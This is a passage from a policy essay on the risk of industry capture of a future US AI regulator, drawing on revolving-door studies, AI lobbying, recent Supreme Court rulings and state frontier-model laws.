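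An AI agency would still need more expertise at the start than the ICC did. A lawyer could learn to read a railroad's price list within months, and the list would look much the same a year later. If a commissioner took three years to understand how AI developers test their models, that knowledge might apply only to models no longer in use.

### When regulators go to work for the industry

Agencies that need specialists often hire them from the industry they regulate and later lose them back to it, a pattern known as the revolving door. Of the 55 doctors who reviewed cancer drug approvals at the FDA between 2001 and 2010, 15 later worked for or advised drug companies. An official who hopes for such a job might go easy on a future employer, or might be strict to demonstrate skills that the employer would pay for.

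*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found strong evidence that US patent examiners were lenient toward law firms that later hired them. The study linked more than a million patent applications to the examiners who decided them and to the firms that later hired some of those examiners. Examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to their future employers. At that rate, an examiner who would normally grant 60 of 100 applications would grant about 68 to 71 if a future employer had filed them.

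An examiner might have favoured a future employer because they liked the firm or received better applications from it. The patent office allocates applications within each technical group more or less at random, so examiners are unlikely to have picked out the easy ones. Tabakovic and Wollmann also found that examiners were 6% to 11% more generous to other firms in the same postal district as their eventual employer, where they had probably been looking for work. The effect was strongest in years when firms were hiring. Patents that examiners granted to future employers later received 21% to 27% fewer citations, a sign of lower quality.

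Since the 1990s, many state-chartered banks have alternated between state and federal examiners every 12 or 18 months. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues used this rotation in *Inconsistent Regulators* (2013) to compare how the two sets of examiners rated the same banks. Federal examiners lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state examiners. States with more lenient examiners had more bank failures, so the leniency probably delayed necessary corrections.

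Agarwal and colleagues found no support for the revolving door as the cause of the difference in ratings. State officials were more lenient when local unemployment was high, which suggests that they worried about the effect on the local economy, and some state agencies also lacked money and skilled staff. An earlier draft of the study reported the same difference in ratings but attributed some of the variation between states to capture by industry. A Commerce Department official who wanted to protect the growth of American AI companies could be lenient for a similar reason, even without wanting to work for one.

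In *Revolving Door and SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia and colleagues followed 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, through 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. About a third of the lawyers left for private law firms, according to The New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*. Most of the evidence suggested that the prospect of such jobs made lawyers more aggressive, though there were also some signs of favours to prospective employers.

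The patent and securities results are compatible if employers were looking for different things. A law firm that files patents benefits directly when an examiner is generous. A firm that defends companies against the SEC needs lawyers who can win hard cases, and an SEC lawyer can demonstrate that ability by winning them for the agency. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) likewise concludes that whether the revolving door is desirable can vary by agency.

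The prospect of a job in industry could make AI officials stricter or more lenient. A developer might want to hire a government tester who had found a dangerous flaw in a rival's model, because it needs people who can find such flaws in its own. An official who decides whether a model may go on sale is more like a patent examiner. The developer gains immediately from a favourable decision, and outsiders may be unable to tell whether a stricter official would have refused.

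Officials can also make themselves more employable by writing complicated rules that companies need former officials to interpret. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) found that more people moved both into and out of bank regulation during periods of intense enforcement. They thought this fitted poorly with officials trading leniency for jobs, and much better with "regulatory schooling", in which officials learn skills that banks will pay for. In AI, complicated rules could be worse for small companies than for large ones, since a large developer can afford to hire the person who wrote them.

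Officials seem to care about keeping these jobs open to them. Some federal restrictions on later employment begin once an official's base salary passes a threshold. In *Closing the Revolving Door*, Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao examined payroll data on 23 million federal employees and found unusually many just below it. They estimated that removing all the restrictions would make regulators almost 3% more lenient, according to Drexel LeBow. Tabakovic and Wollmann warn that restrictions could discourage talented people from joining an agency. But Kalmenovitz and colleagues estimated that tightening them would shrink the supply of people willing to work for the government by only 0.14% on average. The effect could be much larger among AI researchers, who have unusually good alternatives.

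### Models, computers, tests and staff

Officials who recognise how little they know about AI turn to people who know more, many of whom work for the dominant companies. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives this as one reason AI is prone to regulatory capture. An agency would depend on developers for more than advice.

The agency would need access to the models. As long as CAISI cannot compel developers to give it access, it can test only what they agree to share, and developers can decide when to share it. Testing a model that works for hours on a difficult task also takes a lot of computing power, which the agency would have to buy or borrow. If the developer supplied the computers, officials would have to trust that it had set them up the same way it does for customers.

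Testing methods also come largely from the industry. Developers have published their own safety policies and chosen many of the measurements in them. An agency that copied those measurements would save time, but it might miss dangers that the developers had not looked for or preferred not to measure. It would need its own specialists to notice what the measurements left out.

Leading AI companies pay experienced researchers several times the maximum on the regular federal pay scale, which is below $200,000 a year. The patent office struggled to keep its staff even though its pay gap was much smaller. In 2024, an examiner with two years' experience earned about $75,000 to $104,000, while a new patent attorney could earn up to $160,000.

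Congress provided up to $10 million for CAISI's predecessor, the AI Safety Institute, in the 2024 budget. The June 2026 draft included $100 million a year, but the July FRONTIER Act dropped that funding. Paul Christiano, one of the two prominent officials who had left CAISI by then, had led safety research at OpenAI and then founded a nonprofit that tested models for dangerous abilities. A rule against hiring anyone from the industry would have excluded him and many of the people most worried about what these models can do.

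Some government posts also depend on outside funding, which companies can help provide, according to one expert cited in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). The paper also cites a former congressional staffer who said that more technical expertise in congressional offices sometimes makes the strictest forms of regulation less likely. That could mean that the technical experts pass on the industry's views, or that they recognise unworkable proposals. An agency with its own money for staff would at least remove one reason to suspect that its experts pass on the industry's views.

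### How companies influence AI policy

Wei and colleagues carried out one of the early studies of how AI companies influence American policy. In January and February 2024, they held 17 interviews with experts from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. They showed them a list of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most.

| Channel of influence | What it involves | Interviews that named it |
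|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering officials towards some problems and solutions and away from others | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings and events | 13 |
| Influence on universities | Funding research or giving researchers access to computers | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts or choosing which to release | 9 |
| Status | Using the prestige of executives and engineers | 7 |
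| Influence on the media | Shaping news coverage that reaches officials | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Campaign money, speaking invitations and similar benefits | 4 |
| Information overload | Sending officials more material than they can assess | 1 |

Agenda-setting can influence policy without changing anyone's mind about a particular bill. One expert described companies shifting a dispute to technical details, on which they have more data than anyone else. If a hearing is spent on how to measure a model's accuracy, participants may never ask whether the police should use the model at all.

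Most of the experts did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy. Their main fear was weak regulation or none, and only three discussed companies using rules against competitors. One of the three said developers were not seeking barriers to competition because they had not yet made AI a commercial success. That reason is weaker now that the largest developers earn billions. A former congressional staffer suggested that a large company might want Congress to write the company's existing practices into law, so that competitors would have to bear the same costs.

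Wei and colleagues interviewed only 17 experts, some of them found through personal referrals and none then working for a developer of general-purpose models. The numbers reflect what informed outsiders noticed in early 2024 and don't measure how effective each channel was. No expert mentioned companies trying to influence how a regulator would be organised, but the interviews took place before most of the current bills existed.

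*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 patterns of corporate influence and identifies 249 examples in 100 news articles about the negotiation of the EU's AI law and three international AI summits. The most common patterns included the argument that regulation stifles innovation. Under Carpenter and Moss's narrower standard, such an example would not prove capture, since a company can make that argument sincerely and sometimes correctly. The examples also come from events outside the United States.

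#### Evidence in public comments

Wagner's theory of information capture predicts that companies will overwhelm an agency with technical material. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in comments about AI submitted to American agencies. They started with 13,698 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information. Removing duplicates, mass campaigns and comments shorter than two pages left 2,664, and they used AI models to extract the sources each one cited.

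Businesses cited fewer sources than most other organisations. In comments of the same length, universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses, which relied mostly on websites.

Commenters of every kind often cited their own work, and 38 of the 779 organisations that Tran and colleagues examined accounted for 55% of these self-citations. Only ten of the 38 were businesses. However, 64% of businesses' self-citations were to preprints, which are papers that have not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 38% of universities' self-citations.

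These results count against the idea that companies overwhelm agencies with citations in public comments, and information overload also ranked near the bottom of Wei and colleagues' list. But a company can fill a comment with its own technical claims without citing anything, and it can save its best information for private meetings, which a study of public comments cannot detect. Tran and colleagues did not measure whether any comment changed a rule, but they cite Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. An agency may discuss a company's objection at length mainly to protect its decision in court.

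### Lobbyists and campaign money

Lobbying on AI grew quickly once Congress began to consider regulation. Wei and colleagues report that the number of lobbyists working on AI issues rose by 120% in 2023, and that industry had hired 85% of them. OpenAI's spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024. These sums are small compared with the cost of training a model, so a developer would recover its lobbying spending many times over by avoiding even a short delay.

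Some lobbyists know the legislators personally. A senior aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, left for a policy job at Microsoft in 2023. According to one of Wei and colleagues' experts, Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. The hire may have helped Microsoft get the second seat, but Microsoft was also one of the largest companies in the field and might have had two anyway.

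Elections have since attracted much larger sums. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and other investors launched Leading the Future, a network of political committees with more than $100 million in commitments. It supports a single national AI policy instead of a patchwork of state laws. That November it named its first target, Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had sponsored the state's AI safety law and was running for Congress. His position fits Stigler's warning that a legislator who refuses an industry will face an organised opponent.

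Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The opposing group, Leading the Future, started with $100 million, though both could raise more before the November election. Critics should judge both sides by the same test. Anthropic's money supports rules that many voters say they want, but the company could also gain if Congress required the precautions it already takes.

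The effect of such spending is hard to measure, because donors often back candidates who were likely to win anyway. It may matter most for legislators whom no committee has yet attacked. They can see what happened to a colleague and drop a bill before anyone spends money against it.

### Why a divided industry matters

The split over campaign money partly benefits the public. Laffont and Tirole's theory concerns a company that wants officials to hide what they know, whereas a competing AI developer has a commercial reason to report a misleading safety test and the skill to spot one. Few public-interest groups can match that combination. Division also weakens the appearance of industry consensus, which one of Wei and colleagues' experts called "by far the biggest channel of influence". Legislators find it harder to defer to industry experts who disagree with each other.

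Rivals have limits as watchdogs, however, because they will expose a competitor's weak security more readily than a practice they all share, such as limiting what outside testers can see. A developer can also pay a trade association to oppose rules without attaching its own name. Wei and colleagues report that many companies support regulation in public but are much less supportive in private, and that trade associations generally lobby against AI rules. In the public comments, trade associations cited more than three times as many legal sources as businesses did, which Tran and colleagues read as a sign of a similar division of labour.

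Competing companies may also each ask for a rule that suits them. Before 1906, fights between baking powder makers and between whiskey distillers helped to block a food law for years. AI companies could produce the same stalemate. A company that publishes its models could seek an exemption for open weights, while one that sells access through its own computers could ask for monitoring that only it can provide. Congress could also end the stalemate by granting both requests. Disagreement between companies protects the public only if someone else, such as a well-staffed agency, can use what each company reveals about the other.

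## Presidents, courts and states: legal limits on a new agency

Even a well-staffed AI agency that learned of a dangerous model might be unable to stop it. The president could dismiss the official who wanted to act, or a judge could rule that Congress had never given the agency the power to do so. A state might step in, unless the law that created the agency barred states from acting.

### How commissioners gained protection from presidents

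The 1887 Act let a president remove an ICC commissioner only for a stated cause, but at first the interior secretary had to approve the commission's staff and expenses. Congress ended that requirement in March 1889, two days before Benjamin Harrison, a former railroad lawyer, became president. In 1914 Congress gave members of the new FTC the same protection from removal.

President Franklin Roosevelt fired one of those members, Coolidge's appointee William Humphrey, in 1933 over policy differences. Humphrey died a few months later, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary.

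In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), a unanimous Supreme Court sided with Humphrey's estate. Nine years earlier the Court had let a president fire a postmaster at will, but the justices thought the FTC was different because it used "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial" powers and no executive power. For the next ninety years, Congress could create commissions whose members a president could not easily dismiss. In Humphrey's own case the protection favoured industry, since it would have kept a friend of business in office against the wishes of a reforming president.

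### The Slaughter and Cook decisions

In March 2025, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss, President Trump removed Rebecca Slaughter and another FTC commissioner, saying only that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that he also fired Democratic members of agencies that deal with discrimination at work and unsafe products. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that FTC commissioners' protection from removal was unconstitutional and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*.

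The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) sets out the reasoning on both sides. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, began with Article II of the Constitution, which gives "the executive power" to a single president. He reasoned that officials who use that power do so on the president's behalf, so the president must be able to dismiss them at will. The majority also cited the first Congress, which in 1789 treated department heads as removable by the president. The majority then concluded that today's FTC performs executive acts when it writes binding rules, decides cases in-house and sues in federal court.

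Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, answered that the Constitution doesn't mention removal and that its drafters never debated it. Early judges and commentators disagreed about removal, and Congress had relied on removal protection since it created the ICC. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, quotes her objection that six justices had decided "alone" to settle one of the country's oldest debates.

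The majority's view of the modern FTC is well supported, since the agency plainly enforces the law. The majority's account of history is more open to dispute, and so is the exception it made for the Federal Reserve. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court refused 5–4 to let Trump remove Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, while her lawsuit continued. Trump had accused her of false statements on mortgage documents. The Court held that the law required him to explain the evidence and give her a chance to respond. It also found the governors' protection from removal constitutional, because the Federal Reserve follows a tradition of central banking that began with the First Bank of the United States. The *Slaughter* dissenters asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should escape the new rule.

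### What is left of an independent AI commission

Members of Representative Ro Khanna's proposed AI commission would serve fixed terms. Congress could still write those terms into law, but it probably could no longer stop a president from removing members early. In *Slaughter*, the majority treated any agency that carries out a law of Congress "against private parties" as executive. A commission that licensed AI models or sued developers would qualify. One that only tested models and published the results would have a better claim to independence, but it would be about as weak as the ICC was in 1903.

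An AI agency would also have trouble qualifying for the Federal Reserve's exception, because it has no eighteenth-century predecessor. Including removal protection in a bill would be risky. The law firm Paul, Weiss points out that the Court did not decide whether the rest of the FTC's statute could stand without the invalid clause, and expects companies to use that uncertainty to challenge agencies' decisions. A developer could challenge an AI commission's first order on the same grounds. The bills that put the regulator in the Commerce Department avoid this problem, because the president could dismiss everyone in charge.

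The Congressional Research Service lists some substitutes. The Senate can insist on confirming an agency's leaders, and Congress can require a quorum or a supermajority vote before a commission acts. Suppose an AI commission had five members, no more than three from one party, and needed four votes to act. The president's party could not act alone, but if the president fired the two opposition members, the remaining three would be too few to act.

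Whether developers benefit from that paralysis depends on the rest of the law. If they needed the commission's approval before releasing a model, they would want the president to fill the empty seats quickly. But if they could release a model unless the commission objected, they would benefit from the seats staying empty.

In *Slaughter*, the Court also left undecided whether a president can directly fire people whom an agency head appoints, and the Congressional Research Service thinks the decision may affect civil service protections too. Theodore Roosevelt insisted in 1906 that meat inspectors come from the civil service. AI examiners working inside a developer's offices would need similar job security, since the developer's chief executive might be able to complain directly to the White House.

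Congress would also find it hard to take back any power it gave. Justice Neil Gorsuch noted in a separate opinion that a president would probably veto a bill reducing an agency's authority, so Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers. If the original law included an expiry date, the president would instead need Congress's agreement to keep the power.

#### Does presidential control make capture easier?

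One view is that companies can influence a commission more easily when the president can dismiss its members. When commissioners were protected from dismissal, a company that wanted a favour had to persuade most of them, and some would stay in office after the next election. Now the company may need to persuade only the president, who has donors to satisfy and can threaten to dismiss commissioners without doing it. AI executives already use this route. Jensen Huang lobbied for months before Trump approved the sale of Nvidia's chips to China.

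The opposing view is that voters can punish a president but have probably never heard of the commissioners. The ICC protected established truckers for forty years, and no president had to defend that policy as his own. Paul, Weiss expects presidents to change agencies' policies more often after *Slaughter*. That would make it harder for companies to plan, but also harder for established companies to rely on a favourable arrangement for decades.

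The older agencies' history gives neither side of the debate over removal protection much support. ICC commissioners were protected both when they refused the railroads higher rates and when they kept new truckers out. The Bureau of Animal Industry had no such protection and still defied the Chicago stockyards, and Frances Kelsey held up thalidomide at the FDA, whose head the president could fire at will. Removal protection seems to have mattered less than the statute and the officials' outside supporters. But presidential control is a greater danger for AI than it was for meat or medicines, because a few very rich companies deal directly with the White House, which already decides informally what models they may release.

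### What judges would let the agency do

From 1984, federal judges accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute, until the Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). The case concerned a fisheries law that let officials put observers on fishing boats. The law did not settle who paid for observers on herring boats, and officials decided that the owners should, at up to about $710 a day. The Court held that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means, although they may treat an agency's view as informative. An AI law that put government examiners inside laboratories without specifying who pays for them would invite the same kind of lawsuit.

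Congress can still expressly delegate a decision to an agency, and judges still give weight to an agency's findings of fact. The July FRONTIER Act expressly delegates the definition of some terms but not others. The U.S. House text directs the under secretary to write criteria for a "substantial modification" of a model. It also requires developers to report any "loss of control" of a model, but it neither defines the phrase nor clearly authorises anyone to define it. If a model escaped from a test environment and its developer shut it down within minutes, a judge would have to decide whether that was a loss of control.

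The major questions doctrine adds a stricter rule for decisions of great economic or political importance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court required "clear congressional authorization" before the EPA could push power companies away from coal. The Court had applied an earlier form of the doctrine to the FDA, which tried in the 1990s to regulate cigarettes as devices for delivering a drug. In 2000, the Court ruled 5–4 that Congress had not meant to give the FDA that power. Congress granted it in 2009.

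The FTC would face the same objection if it tried to use its authority over unfair business practices to license AI models. The Commerce Department also relied on a law that Congress had not written for the purpose when it used export controls against Anthropic. The Institute for Law & AI calls the powers behind that decision potentially legally questionable, objects that the company got no due process, and wants Congress to pass a statute to replace this kind of improvisation. The SAFE AI Act's limits on how fast models improve would be a much bigger intervention, but they would have a stronger legal basis because the draft expressly grants the power to impose them.

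Courts also limit how an agency can impose fines. An in-house judge at the SEC found that the hedge fund manager George Jarkesy had misled investors, and the SEC fined him and his firm $300,000. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he had a right to a jury, because the charge resembled an ordinary lawsuit for fraud. An AI agency would therefore probably have to go to court to fine a developer for lying about a safety test. But the Court left in place a 1977 decision that allowed officials to impose fines for workplace safety violations without a jury, so it is less certain whether the agency could fine a developer in-house for sending a report late.

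The July FRONTIER Act mostly avoids the problem by sending fines to federal court. For example, the attorney general would have to sue a developer that disobeyed an emergency order. People who wilfully broke such an order could also face up to ten years in prison, which would require a criminal trial. Issuing the order would not require a jury, and it would stay in force during a lawsuit unless the court suspended it.

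| Power | What a bill should state | What the July FRONTIER Act does |
|---|---|---|
| Defining technical terms | Which terms the agency may define by rule | Covers "substantial modification" but not "loss of control" |
| Stopping a model | The power itself and the finding it requires | Allows suspension after a finding of imminent catastrophic risk |
| Investigating an incident | A right to demand documents and testimony | Requires a report but gives no power to demand more |
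| Fining developers | Which court hears the case | Sends enforcement to federal court |
| Charging for inspection | Who pays, and how to divide the cost | Makes the largest developers pay for their own assessments |

The ICC's defeats in 1897 are a warning about both kinds of gap. One ruling held that the power to reject a railroad's rate did not include the power to set one, and judges today might well rule the same way. The other let railroads save their evidence for court. Judges are less likely to repeat that ruling because they now normally review the record the agency compiled. The FRONTIER Act would also let the court in Washington overturn a final emergency order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

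### Why national companies prefer one law

These rulings do not bind state agencies. *Slaughter* is about the federal president, *Loper Bright* rests on a statute for federal agencies, and the Constitution's guarantee of civil juries does not apply in state courts. States have their own constitutions and doctrines, but a state regulator may be able to act more easily than a federal one. If Congress replaces state regulation with federal regulation, a large company would therefore have less paperwork and perhaps a regulator less able to act against it.

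In the nineteenth century the courts sometimes freed companies from state laws before any federal law existed to replace them. The Wabash railroad charged 25 cents per hundred pounds to carry freight to New York from Gilman, Illinois, but only 15 cents from Peoria, which was 86 miles further away. Illinois law banned this practice, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1886 that only Congress could regulate the trip. Shippers then had no regulator to turn to until the Interstate Commerce Act took effect the following spring.

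AI developers can't count on the Supreme Court to strike down state AI laws as it struck down Illinois's railroad rate law in *Wabash*. In 2023 the Court upheld a California law against selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though almost all the farms it affected were in other states. A state AI law that treats local and outside companies alike has a fair chance of surviving a similar challenge, so developers that oppose it need Congress to override it.

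Food companies sought federal help because, before 1906, they could face contradictory state rules on the same product. Massachusetts banned margarine coloured yellow to look like butter, while New Hampshire required sellers to colour it pink. The Supreme Court upheld the Massachusetts law in 1894 and struck down New Hampshire's in 1898, so manufacturers could not easily predict which rules would last.

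The Pure Food and Drug Act did not settle how far states could still regulate food and drugs. In 1912 the Supreme Court let Indiana require sellers of animal feed to disclose its ingredients, because the federal law did not cover that subject. A year later it stopped Wisconsin from making grocers replace federally acceptable labels on corn syrup with ones bearing a name the state had chosen. States could therefore add requirements of their own as long as these did not interfere with the federal law.

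Federal control could also reach business inside a single state. Texas officials kept rates low between Texas towns, which helped Texas merchants compete with those in Shreveport, Louisiana. For 60 cents, a merchant could ship a given weight of freight 160 miles east from Dallas but only 55 miles into Texas from Shreveport. In the *Shreveport* case of 1914, the Court let the ICC order the railroads to end the difference, even by raising rates that Texas had fixed. The decision helped Shreveport and the railroads, but Texas shippers lost their low rates. The case also showed that a state regulator can serve a local interest. Regulators in California could be similarly tempted to favor local companies, since several of the largest AI developers are based there.

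### The state AI laws

Three states have passed laws on frontier models, and Congress has so far declined to override them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI rules, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. President Trump demanded "one Federal Standard" that November and signed an executive order on the subject a month later. But Jung argues in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026) that displacing state laws will take an agreement between the parties.

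| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Enacted in mid-2026 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum fine per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $3 million for later violations |
| Regular filing on the company's ownership | No | Yes | Yes |

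The three state laws are far more alike than the margarine rules were. All three apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and put their heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that California and New York require identical safety frameworks and reports on new models. A developer that reports incidents within 72 hours and hires an auditor would meet the strictest version of each rule. The complaint about a patchwork is therefore weak against the present laws, though it would be stronger if more states wrote their own.

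The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) approves of the common approach, arguing that AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) suggests that the states could set a national standard in practice if Congress does nothing.

#### New York's AI office

New York's RAISE Act creates something close to the agency that the federal government lacks. It puts a new AI office in the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers. As *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains, the office will receive incident reports and quarterly summaries of the risks from large developers' internal use of their models. It can write rules, require more reports, and accept compliance with a federal requirement in place of some state reporting. The state attorney general will bring the large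 penalty cases, while the office can impose only $1,000 a day for a missing or false ownership statement.

Large developers will pay for the office through a proportional levy, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. This is safer than the FDA's arrangement in one respect, because the money does not depend on meeting product review deadlines that the industry helped to negotiate. But very few companies will pay the levy, and each will have good reason to complain about the total. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* raises the more immediate concern that the department doesn't yet have the expertise to judge the reports it receives. The law also lets developers decide how far outsiders assess their models.

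#### Were the state laws written to suit developers?

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* observes that much of the California law requires practices that major companies already claim to follow. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds the same pattern across the states, where modest bills modelled on industry practice became law and the strictest ones failed. In New York, the bill that legislators passed in June 2025 allowed penalties ten times as high as those in the final version, which they later negotiated with Governor Kathy Hochul.

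This looks like corrosive capture, but a legislature might also do it if it wanted some law and doubted that a tougher one would pass. The duties still have value, because a company faces a fine if it breaks its safety framework in New York, which it usually wouldn't for breaking a public promise.

Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* recounts that OpenAI had opposed similar state bills before it endorsed the Illinois one. The company called the process "reverse federalism". In its June blueprint, which Khan analyses, OpenAI asked Congress to copy the state laws into federal law and then displace them. Such a law would keep the duties that developers already find acceptable and stop other states from adding more.

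### A federal ceiling or a federal floor

The July FRONTIER Act's ban on state reporting and audit rules is narrower than the June draft's, but it has no end date. Trahan's office understood the ban to apply to the three existing state laws. But the text bars "new substantive obligations", which could mean only obligations that states adopt later. After *Loper Bright*, a judge would choose between these readings without deferring to the Commerce Department.

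The clause also covers more developers than the federal duties that would replace state law. It protects anyone who builds or owns an AI model, while the federal duties begin at 10²⁶ operations. A developer that trained a dangerous model with half that computing power would not have to report to the federal government, and no state could require it to report. This would recreate the gap that *Wabash* opened in 1886. A second gap could open if a court struck down the federal reporting duties, for example as a violation of free speech, because the bill's ban on state reporting duties would remain.

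The best argument for the July clause is that a frontier model is a national product. A developer can't easily make a separate version for Illinois, so the strictest large state sets the rule for people who can't vote there. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte promises developers "clear rules of the road" instead. Preemption may also be necessary to pass any federal law, since it gives Republicans who dislike regulation something in return for accepting it. Obernolte has not joined the November revision, which drops preemption, and a bill with only Democratic support would be unlikely to survive a Trump veto.

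The best argument for the November revision's federal minimum is that a federal regulator might fail. *Slaughter* makes it easier for one president to weaken a federal agency, but state officials don't work for the president. When federal banking regulators set aside state mortgage laws before the 2008 crisis, borrowers lost state protection just as federal protection was failing. A federal minimum also lets states experiment, as Illinois is doing with audits. The drawback is that developers would have to follow every new state law, which would be hardest for small companies if a state wrote its thresholds badly.

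Congress could override state AI rules for some developers and leave the rest under state law. Federal meat inspection law works roughly this way. States may not add their own requirements for how a federally inspected plant operates, and in 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a California slaughterhouse law for doing so. Plants outside federal inspection remain under state programmes. A similar AI law would exempt developers from a state duty only while they owed the same duty to a federal office.

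## Design features that resisted capture, and which proposals have them

After *Slaughter*, fixed terms would do little to protect an AI regulator from a president who wanted to help the developers. Congress would have to rely on other parts of the statute, such as who pays for the agency and what its officials may decide. The older agencies combined these features differently, so their records provide some evidence about which ones helped.

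Testing whether a design feature helped agencies resist capture requires finding out which agencies had it, whether they treated their industries differently from agencies that lacked it, and what else could explain any difference. The last step is the hardest because Congress did not assign features at random. It often wrote a strict law after a scandal had weakened an industry, and an agency facing a weakened industry might have been strict under any statute. Comparing one agency before and after its powers changed is more reliable than comparing two agencies, but there are few such before-and-after cases.

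### Powers and the burden of proof

The historical evidence most strongly supports limiting a regulator to safety, with no power to control prices or decide how many firms a market needs. The meat, food, vaccine and drug laws all had this limit, and none led to anything like the ICC's forty years of protecting established truckers. The Depression and the railroads' wish to restrain a competitor also shaped the trucking rules, but neither explains why dressed poultry became much cheaper to ship by truck after courts exempted it from those rules.

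A safety law can still reduce competition, as vaccine inspection and drug approval probably did. The SAFE AI Act draft carries a similar risk, because its limits on how fast models improve could hold back developers who are catching up unless it makes allowances for them.

A duty to promote the industry is a likely source of trouble, though the evidence is less clear. The ICC refused the railroads' general rate increases from 1910 to 1917, then favoured the railroads in the 1920s after an Act of Congress told it to aim for a fair return on their capital. The same Act gave it power over minimum rates, so the duty may not have caused the change by itself. The Department of Agriculture was promoting beef when it refused to let a small packer test all its cattle for mad cow disease. But in 1887 it had shut down Chicago's local cattle trade to stop an infection. Wiping out that infection eventually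 helped most cattle owners, whereas wider testing threatened the larger packers with new costs. An AI regulator inside the Commerce Department would often face the harder choice, in which a safety measure reduced sales.

Putting the burden of proof on the company makes a regulator stronger, but it can also protect incumbents. Under the 1906 drug law, prosecutors had to prove their case, and the seller of a worthless cancer cure won. Under the 1938 law, Frances Kelsey could hold up thalidomide by asking for more evidence. Her persistence mattered too, because the drug would have gone on sale if she had done nothing. In 1910 Congress made railroads justify their rate increases, and seven years of refusals followed. This arrangement guards against corrosive capture, since officials can't help a company by neglecting their work. After 1935, however, new truckers had to prove that the public needed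 their service, and established firms used that requirement against them. An AI regulator should therefore make developers prove that their models are safe, but should never make them prove that the market needs those models.

### Money, staff and later jobs

The legal scholar Rachel Barkow made a broader argument about agency design in *Insulating Agencies* (2010). She was concerned with one-sided pressure from a well-organised industry when the public is hardly organised. Lawyers had concentrated on whether the president could fire an agency's leaders, and she identified five other "equalizing factors" that they had mostly neglected. Her approach covers practical conditions such as an agency's funding, its officials' other employment and the role of state enforcers. According to Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, she left aside whether independence from the president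 is constitutional. Most of her advice therefore still applies after *Slaughter*.

The FDA began collecting company fees and working to negotiated deadlines in 1992, which allows a comparison of reviews before and after the change. Extra staff sped up reviews whether taxes or fees paid their salaries, which suggests that the deadlines and repeated negotiations carry more risk than the source of the money. Tax funding also has a weakness, as the meat inspectors' fixed budget showed. A levy that Congress set by formula would avoid both problems, provided that developers could not bargain over it and the agency could spend it without a new vote each year.

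An agency benefits from having its own inspectors and data mainly when the law lets it act on what it finds. The early ICC could demand documents, but railroads saved their best evidence for court. Meat inspectors examined carcasses themselves and could withhold the federal mark on the spot. But when the Department of Agriculture later found salmonella in Supreme Beef's meat, a court ruled that the test results did not justify closing the plant. To limit the risk of inspectors growing close to a company, an agency can follow the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose resident inspectors have offices at the plants but report to regional administrators elsewhere.

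A strong professional reputation gives officials something to lose if they give in to a company. Kelsey and the scientists who led the Bureau of Animal Industry fit this account. Harvey Wiley fits it less well, because he had a national reputation and still tried to help the straight whiskey distillers. The ICC had few experts and still defied the railroads for seven years. Reputation therefore seems helpful but not necessary. Congress can't create a reputation by statute, but it can protect the conditions for one, for instance by letting scientists publish their findings without a political appointee's approval. Moss and Carpenter also list appointing "devil's advocates" inside agencies, an idea from James Kwak's work on cultural capture. An AI agency could assign someone to argue against each major decision to clear a model, which would help most when the officials making the decision had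 all come from the same few companies.

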